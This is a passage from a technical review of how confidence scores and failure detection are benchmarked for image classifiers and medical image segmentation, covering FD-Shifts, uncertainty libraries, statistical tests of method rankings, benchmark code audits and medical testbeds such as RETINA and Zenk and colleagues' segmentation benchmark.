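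The trained networks are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. *FD-Shifts Model Weights for CIFAR-100 Dataset* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) contains 13.9 GB of weights. *FD-Shifts Model Weights for CAMELYON-17-Wilds Dataset* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) contains 33.6 GB of weights for the tissue-slide networks. Zenodo had recorded 23 and 20 downloads, respectively, so few people seem to have rerun these networks.

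A user who has the trained weights doesn't need to train the networks, but still has to run them to get a score for each image. Saved outputs make that step unnecessary too. Traub and colleagues tested AUGRC on the existing benchmark without a graphics processor, and scoring one test set took less than a minute.

Full outputs take up a lot of space, which is partly why people are tempted to store them at 16 bits. For the 750,000 corrupted CIFAR-100 images, 100 logits from each of 50 dropout runs would take about 15 GB at 32 bits. One 64-bit confidence score and a failure label for each image would take only about 7 MB. The smaller file is enough to test a new metric, but computing a new confidence score requires the logits, and a distance-based method also requires the network's internal features.

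Users can evaluate a new confidence score on their own classifier with the RiskCoverageStats class, without the rest of the FD-Shifts repository. According to the documentation, the class takes a list of confidence scores and a list of losses and returns AUGRC and related metrics. The losses can be failure labels, or graded values if some errors are worse than others.

To compare a new score with the published baselines, the user should download the weights of the same networks, run them on each test set, compute the score from the outputs and pass it to the same evaluation code. If the method changes the training, the user has to train new classifiers with the listed settings, preferably several times.

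The direction of the score is easy to get wrong. In FD-Shifts, a higher score means that a prediction is more likely to be right, while *ShiftGuard* defines all of its scores the other way round. Passing *ShiftGuard*'s softmax score to the FD-Shifts code without changing its sign would turn a failure AUROC of 0.923 into 0.077. Most people would notice that, but a weak score with an AUROC of 0.52 would come out at 0.48, which looks like an ordinary disappointing result.

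FD-Shifts now looks more like a fixed reference than a growing benchmark. Its two sets of weights are still at version 1, from February 2023. Traub and colleagues contributed the AUGRC code in 2024 and tried scores based on temperature-scaled logits, but they left newer selective-classification methods to future work. This stability keeps old and new results comparable, but beating the FD-Shifts baselines no longer shows that a method beats the best available alternatives.

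### General-purpose uncertainty libraries

Two larger projects cover some of the same topics. Google's Uncertainty Baselines collects standard methods with complete training code for a range of tasks. *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the developers tuned every baseline extensively so that other researchers could reuse the results without retraining. The developers also wanted to keep small implementation differences from affecting comparisons.

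At the time, Google had released full outputs only for its baselines on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and planned to release more. It could reproduce some baselines exactly, apart from differences caused by hardware. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of the sum.

TorchUncertainty is a library for PyTorch, a widely used neural network toolkit. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first PyTorch uncertainty library that is both organised around evaluation and able to cover many kinds of task. It comes with pretrained models and tutorials. Besides AURC and AUGRC, it calculates the coverage at 5% risk, the risk at 80% coverage and several versions of calibration error. Its package page, *Uncertainty quantification in PyTorch*, lists the label-smoothing study by Xia and colleagues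 among other projects.

| | FD-Shifts | Uncertainty Baselines | TorchUncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Compare confidence scores across kinds of failure | Provide well-tuned reference methods | Provide methods and metrics for new projects |
| Models and outputs | Trained networks for the benchmark | Checkpoints, with full outputs for one task in 2021 | Pretrained models |
| Recent activity | AUGRC code added in 2024 | Code change in February 2026 | Version 0.13.0 in July 2026 |

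Uncertainty Baselines still receives some updates. ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the repository to July 2020 and recorded a code change in April 2025. OpenTrain's *Uncertainty Baselines* lists a later change in February 2026. It rates the project's reproducibility as moderate and warns that incorrectly setting up the hyperparameter search for the retinopathy task can give misleading results.

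TorchUncertainty is easier to recommend for a new project, but a paper that uses it should state the version, because two papers that cite the library may have used different code. The download statistics on pepy.tech's *torch-uncertainty* page show that the newest version made up only 32.6% of downloads over the last quarter, and version 0.11.0 made up another 18.4%.

Neither library replaces the FD-Shifts tests across corruptions, new sites and new classes, but having more than one implementation of AUGRC lets researchers check one against the other. If they run the same saved scores through both, the results should differ only slightly, because one uses a simple average and the other the trapezoidal rule. A larger difference suggests a mistake in handling ties, signs or precision.

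### Repeated training runs and statistical tests

Training a network involves random choices, so two runs with the same settings produce classifiers that make different errors. FD-Shifts averages the convolutional-network results over five runs on most datasets, two on BREEDS, and ten on Camelyon17 because results there vary so much.

A single run, as in *ShiftGuard*, can only show which score was best for one network. Even for that network, softmax, entropy and a combination of the two had failure AUROCs between 0.9230 and 0.9235, too close to tell which was best.

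Ranking the methods hides how large the differences between them are, as Jaeger and colleagues warn beside their own table of ranks. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the first- and second-placed scores on the convolutional network had AURCs of 5.22 and 5.23. On iWildCam, the eleventh- and twelfth-placed scores were also one place apart, but their AURCs were 101 and 143.

Traub and colleagues checked whether their rankings depended on which images were in the test set. They drew 500 bootstrap samples, each the same size as the test set, by picking images at random and allowing repeats. For each sample, they averaged every method's metric over the training runs and ranked the 13 methods. They based the final ranking on each method's average rank over the samples. The analysis took about three hours on one processor core.

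Traub and colleagues then compared the methods in pairs with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-sample differences between two methods by size and checks whether those favouring one method outweigh those favouring the other. Thirteen methods give 156 ordered pairs, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. They therefore applied the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. If they tested all 156 pairs, the strictest cut-off was about 0.0003.

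Most of the rankings were stable under both AURC and AUGRC. This supports the main point, that the two metrics order the methods differently and that the changes aren't just noise from the test images. But the tests are weaker evidence than they seem that one method is better than another.

The main problem is that the Wilcoxon test treats the 500 samples as independent evidence, although they all come from one test set. If the differences between two methods are roughly normally distributed, a method that leads in only 60% of the samples will easily reach significance, even after the Holm correction. Most people would not call that method reliably better. Drawing 5,000 samples from the same images instead of 500 would make even smaller leads significant.

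The tests also leave out most of the uncertainty from training. The researchers averaged over training runs before comparing methods, so the resampling varies the images but not the networks. There were only two runs on BREEDS, and the tests can't show whether another two would have ranked the methods in the same order.

Traub and colleagues also report that a method sometimes ranked below its neighbour despite being significantly better in the Wilcoxon test. Suppose method A comes third and method B fourth in 400 samples, while in the other 100 A drops to tenth and B comes third. A's average rank is 4.4 and B's is 3.8, so B is placed higher. But A beats B in 80% of the samples, and the Wilcoxon result is in A's favour even if each of its 100 losses is larger than any of its wins. Traub and colleagues advise against choosing a single best score from the ranking alone and recommend looking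 more closely at individual results.

Resampling one test set also reveals little about performance on a different one. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) offer a simple check of whether one method's lead over another holds across systems. They audited benchmarks for fault diagnosis, in which a program must identify which part of a large online service caused a failure. For each pair of published methods, they compared the average lead across several systems with the standard deviation of that lead from system to system. The lead held on every system in 14 of the 15 cases where the average was larger than the standard deviation, but the order reversed on at least one system in 6 of the 8 cases where it was smaller.

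The same check works on FD-Shifts results. On ordinary test images, the vision transformer's average AURC over the six datasets is 17.9 for plain softmax and 22.1 for dropout-averaged softmax. This lead of about 4 for plain softmax is much smaller than its standard deviation of about 11, and it comes entirely from iWildCam. Dropout averaging was better on the other five datasets. Jaeger and colleagues report each dataset separately, so readers can see this.

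### What releasing code does not settle

Statistical tests will not catch a mistake in the code that produced every number in the comparison. Publishing the code lets others look for mistakes, but Hu and colleagues found that a benchmark's result can remain surprisingly uncertain even when its code is public.

RCAEval, one of the audited benchmarks, provides two tables of measurements for each failure in two of its applications. The raw export has hundreds of columns, sometimes more than a thousand, and the reduced table has from a few dozen to about two hundred. The documentation matches the reduced table, but the released program reads the raw one, and the lines of code that would switch between them are disabled.

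On one of these applications, the BARO method scored 0.960 with the reduced table and 0.576 with the raw one. On the other, it scored 0.779 and 0.261. BARO's developers, who also built RCAEval, had reported 0.95 and 0.81, so they had almost certainly used the reduced table. Running the benchmark exactly as released would have made BARO look far worse than they reported. The choice of table also reversed the order of two other methods, CIRCA and RCD, on both applications, and the difference between them was statistically clear with either table.

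Hu and colleagues also found methods that had stopped working without reporting an error. CausalRCA relied on a function that a later version of another library removed. The released code set a minimum version for that library but no maximum, so a new installation could pick up the later version. The program caught the resulting error and returned the columns of the input table in their original order as its diagnosis. This happened in all 30 test cases with the newer library and in none of 30 with the older one.

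A duplicated column heading in 50 input files also caused CIRCA to fail on 49 of them and again return the columns in their original order. This produced the only statistically supported reversal between published methods in that part of the benchmark. The reversal disappeared when the researchers removed the extra heading. The current version of RCAEval fixes both faults.

In these faults, as in the AURC code that processed ties in file order, the order of the input affected a result that should not depend on it. A researcher can run a similar check on confidence scores by shuffling the test file, rerunning the evaluation and seeing whether the AURC changes. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem in the Geifman code.

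Audits in other areas have found similar problems. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) identified 15 recurring faults in eight cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. One benchmark cut off output at the first line break, so a model that began with some lines of reasoning was stopped before it gave an answer. Removing this rule and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. When the researchers ran all eight benchmarks under standardised settings, nine of ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. These settings also involve choices, such as using a language model to judge answers, and the researchers present their system as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive evaluator.

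Saved outputs also let them isolate the effect of changing only how they extracted or scored an answer, which code alone could not do. They could reuse the stored responses, so any difference in the result had to come from that change. They had to generate new responses if they changed the prompt.

*ShiftGuard* is a smaller example from image classification. Its release includes the saved outputs and a separate script that rebuilds the scores and checks the reported results. The saved inputs show that the standalone softmax score was one minus the top probability, while the combined scores used the top probability. This difference did not affect the predictions, but a reader who assumed that both used the same quantity would have misread the sign of a coefficient in the combined model.

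Making everything public also has a drawback, because developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and adjust their systems until the score improves. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list this among 57 ways in which 26 language-model benchmarks could mislead their users. Developers could do this with FD-Shifts too, since its test images and labels are public. McGregor and colleagues suggest restricting access to the test, but acknowledge that openness may serve research better. Their severity ratings are expert judgements, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark reached only moderate agreement.

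Few researchers release the outputs outsiders need to check their comparisons. Hu and colleagues examined 23 fault-diagnosis papers. Seven came with case-by-case outputs for at least one method, and three of those seven covered only a single demonstration case. Hu and colleagues could access the releases of 21 papers, and none contained enough to recompute all the main comparisons without rerunning the methods. They released their own outputs as a single table of 19,893 rows, with the settings that produced each row.

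## Testbeds for medical image classification

Most of the evidence on confidence scores comes from everyday photographs. Several groups have built testbeds from medical images, where a silent failure can mean a missed disease. The early testbeds covered only diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness.

### Referring uncertain retina photographs

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a network on 35,126 retina photographs from a public competition. They ran the network repeatedly on each image with Monte Carlo dropout and used the standard deviation of the predicted disease probabilities to measure uncertainty. They then set aside the most uncertain images, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured how well the network did on the rest.

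Referring 20% of images raised the accuracy of detecting any retinopathy from about 87% to at least 90%. For moderate or worse disease, referring 30% raised the diagnostic AUC (the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a healthy one) from 0.927 to 0.956, and from 0.955 to 0.978 on Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 photographs.

Leibig and colleagues reported that ordinary softmax confidence gave no consistent improvement, which conflicts with later medical results. The conflict may be partly because they judged referral largely by the diagnostic AUC of the remaining images, which can move in the opposite direction to accuracy.

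*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) presents the RETINA Benchmark. It extends an earlier open benchmark on the same disease, *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), with a larger network, more methods and two kinds of distribution shift. Band and colleagues compared six training methods, each as a single network and as an ensemble of three, over at least six random seeds.

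In the severity test, the networks were trained without any severe cases and then evaluated on 3,524 of them. Referral worked reasonably well. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy on the severe cases after referring about half of them, while an ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more.

In the country test, the networks were trained on photographs from the United States and then classified 2,929 photographs from India, taken with different equipment. All figures below are percentages.

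| Images and method | Accuracy, no referral | Half referred | 70% referred | Diagnostic AUC, no referral | Half referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 |
| India, ordinary network | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| India, Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| India, deep ensemble | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
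| India, mean-field ensemble | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

With Monte Carlo dropout, referring half the images raised accuracy by only 1.3 points in India, against 6.5 in the United States. Yet before any referral, the diagnostic AUC was higher in India, and nearly every method met the British health service's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian images. A clinic that checked only AUC, sensitivity and specificity would probably have trusted the system.

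Band and colleagues conclude that for most methods the uncertainty estimates in India were no better than random referral. That is about right for the ordinary network but too harsh on the deep ensemble, whose accuracy rose by almost five points while its AUC fell. Accuracy and AUC can move in opposite directions because referral changes the mix of cases. Suppose a network confidently classifies all 100 remaining eyes as healthy, but ten are diseased. Its accuracy is 90%, but its AUC is only 50% if the diseased eyes score no higher than the others. An AUC that low is a warning about confident misses, but it doesn't measure how well referral catches errors.

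The mean-field ensemble, which learns a range for each network weight instead of a single value, had the best accuracy after referral in India. In the United States, it was less accurate than the ordinary network before referral, so testing only there would not have identified it as the best method for India.

RETINA covers one diagnostic task and almost only Bayesian methods, which treat a network's weights as uncertain. Bernhardt and colleagues criticize both limits and also object that its ordinary network was trained without dropout. They trained the same type of network on the same American photographs, always with dropout, and got a diagnostic AUC of 0.899 whether they left dropout on at test time (Monte Carlo dropout) or turned it off. In RETINA, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.874 and Monte Carlo dropout had 0.914, so much of that gap probably came from the difference in training.

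### Nine scores on six datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues built a broader testbed for errors on familiar kinds of images. The table gives accuracy for the first four datasets and diagnostic AUC for the last two.

| Dataset | Task | Width in pixels | Single network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Colon tissue, nine classes | 28 | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells, eight classes | 28 | 66.3% | 68.2% |
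| OrganAMNIST | Organs in abdominal CT, eleven classes | 28 | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound: normal, benign or malignant | 224 | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Chest X-rays, pneumonia or not | 224 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| EyePACS | Retina photographs, sight-threatening disease or not | 512 | 0.899 | 0.918 |

Of the nine confidence scores, softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and ConfidNet are familiar. DOCTOR computes its score from the sum of squared class probabilities. The Laplace approximation and SWAG estimate a spread of plausible weights around the trained ones. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. DUQ needs a specially trained network and measures the distance to each class's centre.

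All the scores on a given dataset used the same architecture, and every network trained with dropout. Only the Monte Carlo method kept dropout on at test time. The researchers trained each network from five random seeds. Each of their five ensembles combined a different set of three of those five networks, so the ensembles shared members, and the spread between them probably understates the true variation.

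Bernhardt and colleagues reported failure AUROC and the share of errors missed at a 20% false alarm rate. For the second measure, they set the threshold so that 20% of correct predictions went to a doctor, then counted the errors the system still accepted. With 1,000 scans and 100 errors, the doctor would reread 180 correct predictions. If the missed share were 40%, the doctor would also see 60 errors, and the other 40 would be silent failures.

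No score consistently beat softmax on either measure. The scores detected errors much better than chance, with failure AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset, but the share of missed errors was still very high on most datasets. The result also held on two further architectures, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50. That check left out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ because each needed separate training, so the evidence against them comes from one type of network.

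Ensembles improved classification performance on all six datasets, though only slightly on BUSI. They did not consistently rank errors better, but they can still make a system safer by making fewer errors. If an ensemble and a single model both had a failure AUROC of 0.85 on OrganAMNIST, the ensemble's higher accuracy alone would cut the AUGRC from 0.018 to 0.014. That is about four fewer silent failures per 1,000 cases, averaged over all coverages.

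Some of the individual comparisons are weak. The researchers could not find settings that gave DUQ a competitive classifier on BUSI or EyePACS. Its accuracy on BUSI was 56%, so its results there provide little evidence about the score. The BUSI test set has only about 156 images, and a typical network misclassifies around 40 of them. TrustScore did badly on kidney cells and pneumonia, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly.

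On the two-class datasets, the softmax baseline can give very different confidences to images that are equally close to the cut-off for calling disease. Bernhardt and colleagues chose this cut-off so that 20% of healthy validation images would be false positives, and used the probability of the predicted class as the confidence. If the cut-off were 0.2, an image with a disease probability of 0.19 would be classified as healthy with a confidence of 0.81, while an image at 0.21 would be classified as diseased with a confidence of 0.21. Using the distance from the cut-off as the confidence would avoid this and might make the baseline stronger.

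### Corruptions, new clinics and new forms of disease

PathMNIST's training and test images come from different clinics, but Bernhardt and colleagues did not set out to test distribution shifts. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested such shifts in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* by applying the FD-Shifts approach to four biomedical tasks. They altered images in each task with brightness changes, motion blur, elastic distortion and noise. They also held out some clinics or imaging batches (an acquisition shift) and some types of lesion (a manifestation shift).

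The skin task combines four public collections, and models classify each image as benign or malignant. The chest X-ray task combines three collections. The microscopy images come from 51 experimental batches, ten of which the researchers held out. The lung task uses CT slices of nodules, with spiky or low-texture nodules held out. The table gives AURC (lower is better) as a percentage, averaged over three training runs.

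| Task and test | Softmax | Dropout-averaged softmax | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers training, dropout-averaged softmax | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ordinary | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-ray, corrupted | 18.6 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| Chest X-ray, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 24.4 | 23.5 |
| Skin, ordinary | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.611 | 0.801 |
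| Skin, corrupted | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.979 | 0.893 | 1.08 |
| Skin, new clinic | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.787 | 0.882 |
| Skin, new lesion types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 45.5 |
| Microscopy, ordinary | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 7.46 | 12.9 |
| Microscopy, corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Microscopy, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 33.2 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodules, ordinary | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 3.97 | 4.99 |
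| Lung nodules, corrupted | 8.18 | 7.13 | 7.50 | 9.04 | 9.41 |
| Lung nodules, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 20.2 |

Bungert and colleagues conclude that no published method beats softmax across a realistic range of failures. Averaging softmax over dropout runs came close, doing better than plain softmax on eight of the 13 tests, equally well on four and worse on one. The four ties are all on skin images, and the scores match to three digits, which suggests that dropout barely changed that network's outputs.

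They also write that earlier methods fail to outperform softmax even in the settings they were proposed for. Their results support a weaker claim, that these methods don't consistently outperform it. For example, ConfidNet did better than softmax on ordinary lung nodules, with an AURC of 5.77 against 6.69.

Some failures are severe. One system had an AURC of 49.3 on new skin lesion types, about what coin tosses with random confidence scores would give. It scored 0.544 on familiar lesions, so its developers would have had little reason to expect this failure.

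Averages over several shifts also hide cases where a method does well on one shift and poorly on another. The score by DeVries and Taylor ranked best when the new images came from a New York cancer centre but did poorly when they came from a Barcelona hospital, so a good result at one new clinic is weak evidence of how a score will do at another. Dropout averaging made failure detection worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones.

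Bungert and colleagues released SF-Visuals, a tool for investigating the causes of failures. It compresses the classifier's internal features into a three-dimensional map with one dot per image, which users can colour by class, clinic or type of failure. It also shows typical images from each group and the errors with the highest confidence scores.

In the skin images, some malignant lesions from the New York centre fell deep within the benign cluster. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, and several caused silent failures. Another confident error lay so far inside the benign cluster that the researchers suspected a rare lesion type or a wrong label. They could see that the new chest X-rays were blurrier, but said that further analysis would need a clinical expert.

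These explanations are plausible, but they come from a few selected images and are not tests of cause. The map may also miss some problems because it relies on the classifier's own features. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that such features can mask low-level differences in the image signal that harm performance. A network learns to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, so images with the same acquisition problem may not end up close together. Halimi and colleagues instead look for failures in the images' frequency content.

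Bungert and colleagues didn't test Mahalanobis distance, and adding it would require some care. In *The Invisible Gorilla*, Anthony (2026) used it to detect ink marks on skin images and found that the results varied considerably with the network layer that supplied the features.

### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tests a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network makes 303,768 decisions, one for each pairing of an X-ray with one of up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia. A network flags a finding when its output passes a threshold tuned on NIH data. The confidence score is the margin, which is the distance between the output and that threshold.

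The table shows the convolutional network's results. The NIH column covers half of the test patients because the other half was used to fit combined scores. The shares of missed findings are calculated from the study's counts of positive cases and errors.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| True findings missed | 55% | 70% | 66% |
| Failure AUROC of the margin, flagged findings | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

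The network could still rank diseased images above healthy ones after the move, but its thresholds no longer worked. At Stanford, its sensitivity to oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1%, or about one of the 121 cases. Its diagnostic AUC for oedema there was still 0.83, so a local threshold could have recovered many of the missed cases.

Confidence scores helped moderately. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the flags cut the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%, but a doctor would still have to check them all.

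The study's main question was whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, could catch further errors. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to a detector that used the margin and the agreement between an image and its mirror image. The addition raised failure AUROC by at most about 0.01, and lowered it by 0.023 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. At a given confidence, maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

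The main analysis covers flagged findings, where the errors are false alarms. Missed findings may matter more to patients, and they outnumbered false alarms at both new sites. The margin ranked decisions better among unflagged findings, with failure AUROCs between 0.697 and 0.842. But in Hanoi the 985 misses were spread among 34,828 unflagged decisions, so finding them would still take a lot of rereading.

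*FailCatcher* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2026), a newer toolkit that combines many of these elements, covers eight medical datasets of small images, including the three that Bernhardt and colleagues used. It adds outside test sets of abdominal CT, tissue slides and skin images. It compares ten approaches, including softmax, maximum logit, ensembles and distances to nearby training images, and reports failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC. The trained models are public, but the licence prohibits commercial use. The chest X-ray researchers cite both the accompanying preprint and Bernhardt and colleagues for the finding that no score consistently beats simple baselines.

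None of these testbeds includes Shin and Kim's method, CANARY. It helped most where softmax ranked errors poorly, so a natural place to try it would be flagged findings on chest X-rays, which confidence ranks only moderately well.

### From test results to clinical use

Bernhardt and colleagues say that users of their testbed should validate its conclusions locally, on data representative of the planned use. The oedema result shows why the thresholds need local validation. A different patient mix can also change the error rate, even if the classifier's accuracy on each class stays the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports that 27 of 103 masses were malignant at one site and 447 of 449 at another. A classifier that catches 80% of malignant masses and correctly clears 95% of benign ones would misclassify about 9% of masses at the first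 site and 20% at the second. A threshold that kept errors below 5% at the first site might not do so at the second.

Local validation is hardest for rare diseases. The Stanford test set has only 16 cases of collapsed lung. Even if a system caught all 16, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be 17%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases with no misses. Small samples also limit methods with formal guarantees, such as conformal prediction, which uses labelled cases to turn a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee holds for any number of labelled cases, but that its practical value depends heavily on that number.

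Wrong labels make failure detection look worse than it is, sometimes substantially. Suppose a two-class model is right on 95% of scans and its confidence score ranks every error below every correct prediction. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, half of the apparent errors are correct predictions, and the score's failure AUROC falls from 1.00 to about 0.75. Real labelling mistakes probably cluster on difficult images, where confidence is also lower, which would reduce the effect. The NIH labels came from automatic searches of radiology reports, so some of the network's "false alarms" there are probably real findings. The Stanford and Hanoi labels are more trustworthy because they came from panels of radiologists.

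An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. If 2% of accepted predictions are wrong for 900 patients and 12% for another 100, the overall error rate is only 3%. The main results of Bernhardt and colleagues, Bungert and colleagues and the chest X-ray study do not break down failure detection by age, sex or ethnicity. Public data often make such breakdowns difficult. In the Hanoi test set, the files include sex for only 1,254 of the 3,000 X-rays and age for 468. Even complete patient data would not reveal unrecorded differences in how the images were acquired.

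Some newer work does examine patient groups. LabMedica's *Uncertainty Aware AI Tool Improves Digital Pathology for Cancer Subtyping* (2026) describes TRUECAM, which analyses tissue slides and can leave difficult cases to a pathologist. It met error targets its developers had set in advance and improved fairness across sex and race. A hospital comparing such systems would also want to know how often each group's cases go to a pathologist, because a system can equalise error rates among the cases it classifies itself by referring one group far more often.

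None of these evaluations covers what happens after a doctor takes over. RETINA removes the referred images and scores the rest, so its results don't measure how many of the referred cases the doctor would get right. Bernhardt and colleagues note that a wrong prediction can mislead even expert readers, so the benefit of referral may depend on whether the doctor sees the model's answer first. The chest X-ray researchers did not test how radiologists would use their heatmaps either.

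## Testbeds for medical image segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, or every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan, to show where an organ or tumour is. Doctors use these labels to measure tumours and plan radiotherapy, and researchers run the networks on more scans than anyone could check by eye. Zenk's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Algorithms in the Context of Federated Data* (2025), describes a competition that tested 41 brain-tumour models on scans from 32 institutions. The models did well on average but were not robust in the worst case at 13 of the institutions.

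### The Dice score

Researchers usually measure the quality of a segmentation with the Dice score, which compares the network's outline with an expert's:

Dice = 2 × (voxels that both marked) ÷ (voxels the network marked + voxels the expert marked)

Suppose an expert marks 100 voxels as tumour and the network marks 80, 72 of them inside the expert's outline. The Dice score is 2 × 72 ÷ (80 + 100) = 0.80. A perfect match scores 1, and two outlines with no overlap score 0.

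Whether a score of 0.80 counts as a failure depends on the use. The network in the example underestimates the tumour's volume by 20%, which may be too much for tracking growth but would hardly matter for just finding the tumour. Many studies pick a cut-off anyway and give every segmentation below it a failure label of 1. With a cut-off of 0.80, a score of 0.79 gets the same label as 0.10, while 0.81 counts as a success.

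### From pixel confidences to one score per image

The confidence scores for classifiers also work on single pixels. If a network gives class probabilities for each pixel, the entropy of those probabilities gives a map of its uncertainty. But a hospital usually has to accept or reject the whole segmentation, so it needs one number per image. The obvious choice is the average entropy over all pixels.

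A plain average of entropy over all pixels makes large organs look more uncertain than small ones. Networks' predictions tend to be uncertain at borders, where even experts draw slightly different lines, and a large organ has a longer border. Suppose two images of 100 × 100 pixels each show one square organ, 10 pixels wide in the first and 40 in the second, and the entropy is 0.6 on the organ's outermost ring of pixels and zero everywhere else. The ring has 36 pixels on the small organ and 156 on the large one, so the average entropy is 0.0022 for the first image and 0.0094 for the second, which is more than four times as high.

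But if the network wrongly leaves out the whole ring, the Dice score is 0.78 for the small organ and 0.95 for the large one. A hospital that ranked the two segmentations by average entropy would send the better one to a doctor first.

In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tried two ways around this. One slides a small window over the uncertainty map and keeps the highest total. The other averages only the pixels above an uncertainty threshold. They also point out that combining pixels poorly in one method can make a rival method look good. An earlier study compared a new score that needed no combining step with baselines that all used the plain average, so the new score's advantage may have come partly from the baselines' averaging.

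### Zenk and colleagues' benchmark

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of these choices. It has four requirements for evaluation, three of which come from FD-Shifts, developed by some of the same researchers: measure failure detection directly for any method that produces a score, count both the quality of the predictions and their ranking, and test on realistic sources of failure. It adds the requirement that the evaluation should work with any definition of risk, graded or yes-or-no.

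The benchmark defines risk as 1 − Dice, averaged over the structures if there are several, and uses AURC as its main metric. An AURC of 0.10 therefore means that the mean Dice score of the accepted segmentations, averaged over all coverages, is 0.90.

Zenk and colleagues illustrate the case for graded risk with four segmentations whose risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping either the first two or the last two in a perfect ranking lowers the Spearman rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, although only the first swap does much harm. The AURC rises from 0.335 to 0.435 with the first swap but only to 0.336 with the second. This is partly because AURC gives extra weight to the most confident predictions, but AUGRC would also rise much more with the first swap.

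All the data are public. Five of the datasets contain 3D scans, and the sixth is a small 2D set for quick experiments.

| Dataset | Training cases | Familiar test cases | Shifted test cases | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 50 | 50 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 60 | 390 | Other scanner makers |
| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 6 | 86 | Other institutions |
| Covid lung lesions, CT | 160 | 39 | 70 | Other institutions |
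| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | 0 | None |
| Brain tumour, 2D slices | 939 | 313 | 1,252 | Artificial corruptions |

The kidney set has no shift, but many of its ordinary cases are hard enough to cause failures. For each dataset, the researchers split the training cases in five ways and trained five networks with different random seeds on each split, for a total of 25. The five networks from each split form an ensemble.

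They computed pixel entropies from a single network, from Monte Carlo dropout (usually ten runs) and from the ensemble. They then combined the entropies by plain averaging, by averaging away from the borders, or by keeping the least confident window. Two further methods learn how to combine them, each using a regression forest (a collection of decision trees) to estimate the Dice score. One forest uses a large standard set of shape and texture measurements called radiomics features. The other uses five simple features: the average confidence in the foreground, the background and the border, the size of the foreground, and the number of separate pieces.

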